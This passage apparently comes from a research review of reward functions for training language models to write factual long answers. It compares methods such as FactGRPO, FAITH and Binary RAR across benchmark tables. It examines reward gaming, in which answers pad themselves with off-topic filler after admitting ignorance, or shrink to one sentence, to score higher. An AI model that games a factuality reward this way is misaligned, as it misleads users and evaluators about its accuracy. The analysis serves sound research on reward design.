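| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| *FLAME* | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

| General instructions (248 prompts) | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported and relevant | Precision, filtered | F1-at-19, filtered |
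|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.4 | 19.9 | 0.618 | 15.9 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| *FLAME* | 26.6 | 18.2 | 0.621 | 14.5 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 28.1 | 18.1 | 0.598 | 14.4 | 0.484 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 33.1 | 20.8 | 0.582 | 16.9 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 17.6 | 0.624 | 13.2 | 0.471 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.012 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. Without the relevance filter, FactGRPO had the highest F1-at-K on both sets, at 0.383 against 0.370 for the untrained model on biographies and 0.626 against 0.615 on general instructions, but neither difference was statistically significant. With the filter, FactGRPO had a statistically significant gain of 0.017 on biographies.

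FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote only one short sentence for each. Supervised training on short answers cut its average biography from 274 words to 3, and the length stayed there during reinforcement learning.

Nearly all the changes in the other models also came from supervised training. FactGRPO's unfiltered F1 on biographies was 0.394 after supervised training alone, compared with 0.383 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training cut its refusals on short questions from 81% to 42% and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 42% to 24%. Across the methods, reinforcement learning changed precision and F1-at-K on long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant.

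### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two fifths of the long answers. Filler appeared in between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies for each method except FAITH, which had one. The FactGRPO reward rises with the number of filler claims, but this doesn't by itself prove that filler raises the reward, since a well-supported answer may contain more claims of every kind.

Individual answers show more clearly that the reward favors filler. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it might have no information on him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term was 0.93, more than the 0.92 that response A would earn with a perfect verifier and a win in the judge's comparison. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. In both cases the model had admitted ignorance, and it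 would have earned nothing if it had stopped there.

However, the comparison doesn't establish that training on this reward made filler more common. FactGRPO's biographies contained filler 36% of the time, the bottom of the range across methods. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported ones gives about 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On general instructions, FactGRPO had 4.4 filler claims (25% of its supported claims) and the untrained model had 4.0 (20%). Adding the judge's term to the reward made little difference, since an earlier run without it produced 4.8 filler claims.

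### What relevance filtering and K change

Relevance filtering lowered the precision of every long-answer method by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. FactGRPO lost the most on general instructions, falling from the highest precision of all methods to a tie for the lowest among the long-answer ones. The human audit suggests these drops are too large, because the annotators agreed with only 55% of the labels that marked a claim irrelevant. Scaling the drops by that share reduces them to about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general instructions.

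The size of the drops implies that the filter removes irrelevant claims from S but leaves them in n, so filler counts as an error. A training reward built this way would penalize every filler claim. Response B, which overtakes A under the smoothed ratio by adding 31 filler claims, would instead fall to 28/72, or 0.39. But every relevant claim that the filter wrongly removed would add to the false-refute rate. Amatya and colleagues propose rewards that credit only relevant, supported claims but did not train with one.

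Changing K affects the scores more than any of the training methods did. The next table shows F1-at-K for the same biographies at the K values that different pools of models produce.

| Model | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| *FLAME* | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.326 |
| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
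| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.311 |
| FactGRPO (first run) | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |

Changing K moves the untrained model's score by 0.11, more than six times FactGRPO's significant gain. The methods rank in the same order in every column, so K matters mostly when comparing scores from different papers. But it can also determine whether a small gain is significant, and FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant at K = 23.

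The evidence source also affected the ranking. FactGRPO's precision was slightly below the untrained model's with web evidence but significantly above it with Wikipedia evidence.

### Every reward applied to every model's answers

Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each of the five rewards. They left out FAITH's answers, which are too short to compare per word. The first row gives the untrained model's scores, and the other rows give differences from them. The *FLAME*, FactAlign and FAITH columns are per thousand words.

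| Answers from | *FLAME* reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (score) | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.39 | −1.00 | 3.85 |
| *FLAME* | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.35 | +1.03 | −3.97 |

*FLAME*'s reward ranks the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with *FLAME*. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both give their highest scores to *FLAME*'s answers, although *FLAME* doesn't lead on any benchmark. FactGRPO has a large lead under its own reward because that reward includes a format check. Every other model scores −1 because it doesn't separate reasoning from answer in the required way, and FactGRPO averages only 0.03 because many of its answers fail the check too.

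Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of factuality. The table supports this conclusion less strongly for the claim-based rules than for the short-answer ones, because dividing *FLAME*'s reward by word count penalises long answers, which the precision ratio alone doesn't do, and the FactGRPO column measures formatting.

### Which findings survive the study's limits

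All these models have 8 billion parameters, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method once. Their significance tests resample the prompts, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The *FLAME* model was also trained on answers from Llama-2 70B, although the method calls for the model's own answers.

The limits matter most for FactGRPO, which trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and updated an adapter instead of all the weights. Its average reward over successive blocks of 80 steps was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. Because the reward hardly increased, we can't tell from this run whether optimizing it leads to better accuracy or more filler. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a small gain.

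The finding that no method beat the untrained model therefore covers only short adapter training on one small model, and it doesn't show which aggregation rules work better. For the same reason, the similar results of online and offline training are weak evidence that the two are equivalent.

The findings about scoring are more reliable because they concern fixed texts, so longer training wouldn't change them. The smoothed ratio rewards off-topic claims, a precision average can rank a one-sentence answer first, and the choice of K shifts F1 by a tenth or more.

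### Continuous and binary rewards side by side

*Only Say What You Know* directly compared the VeriScore reward and Binary RAR as baselines for its own method. Both baselines used GRPO with a KL penalty, and the continuous VeriScore reward had the same three terms as Chen and colleagues' reward. The test covered five models and five benchmarks with 1,540 prompts in total.

The two rewards produced nearly the same F1, as the section on all-or-nothing rewards showed for four of the models. On the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, F1 averaged 59.5 with the VeriScore reward and 60.1 with Binary RAR. The paper gives no error bars. If repeated scores for the same response have a standard deviation of about 10 points, as the results of Amatya and colleagues imply, scoring noise alone would give the difference between the averages a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

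Splitting F1 into its parts shows where the gains came from.

| Model | Precision: untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Recall: untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
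| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The large F1 gain on Llama-3.1-8B came entirely from recall, which rose by about 13 points under both rewards while precision stayed flat. Binary RAR is unlikely to have caused this because it doesn't reward detail. The Llama models don't reason before answering by default, so the researchers first gave them supervised training to do so. This training was common to both rewards and is a better explanation, if the untrained rows show the models before it.

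Binary RAR's lead in precision on Qwen3-8B also comes almost entirely from one benchmark, Factory, where it scored 67.6 against 56.9 for the VeriScore reward. Its recall there was 73.1 against 84.3, so the model probably left more out.

### Whether the results agree with those of Binary RAR's designers

Independent comparisons differ on how much either reward improves accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the same two Qwen models on biographies, where the share of correct claims changed as follows.

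| Model | Study | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chen, Asai and colleagues | 23.8% | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | *Only Say What You Know* | 30.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chen, Asai and colleagues | 18.1% | 38.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | *Only Say What You Know* | 26.3% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

The two studies use different checkers, but the untrained scores are too close for that to explain a doubling in one study and a slight fall in the other. The training runs probably differed more. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the larger model and 0.003 for the smaller one, and in their ablation a change of this size determined whether answers stayed informative. *Only Say What You Know* gives the formulas for its baselines but not the KL coefficient, the weights of the detail and relevance terms, or the number of steps.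 Baselines also tend to get less tuning than the method a paper proposes. The clearest advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for Binary RAR was on AlpacaEval, which the later study didn't test.

The comparison between the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards doesn't isolate the aggregation rule either. The VeriScore reward treated missing evidence as an error and checked each claim against four 256-token passages, while Binary RAR's verifier read longer passages for the whole response. In the same set-up, training only on a language model's score for overall quality raised the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Such a score may therefore help keep answers relevant, but it can't replace a factual term in the reward.

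Two studies of related tasks isolate the effect of the reward more cleanly. *SEVA* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to check whether sources support a claim, comparing a binary reward with a graded one that also credits the process and keeping all other settings the same. The model's F1 was 64.9 before reinforcement learning. After 350 steps, it had reached 69.0 with the graded reward but had not improved with the binary one, where it was below 65.

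*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward functions to the same 6,000 training responses. The pass-or-fail reward was above zero for only 21 of them. The responses came in groups of six, so this reward would have given no signal in at least 979 of the 1,000 groups. The study didn't train a separate policy on each reward, and neither task involves writing long factual answers, but both show the drawback of an all-or-nothing rule when few responses pass. Binary RAR avoids much of this problem by passing any answer that the evidence doesn't contradict.

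### Labels for single reasoning steps

The main method in *Only Say What You Know* beat both reinforcement learning rewards on all five models. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer without the content of unreliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the reliability labels and the rewritten answer. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 and recall fell from 79.4 to 73.1, for an F1 gain of 3.5 points.

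The reader's calculation from the precision section, applied to steps instead of claims, justifies the threshold. Thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in practice, and they also make the labels tolerant of verdict errors. With the strict verifier, a step containing three true claims counts as reliable 78% of the time at a threshold of 0.4, compared with 34% under FactAlign's sentence rule.

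This result supports using the verdict on each part of a response separately, but the methods compared differ in much more than the reward. This method uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and a stronger model writes its target answers.
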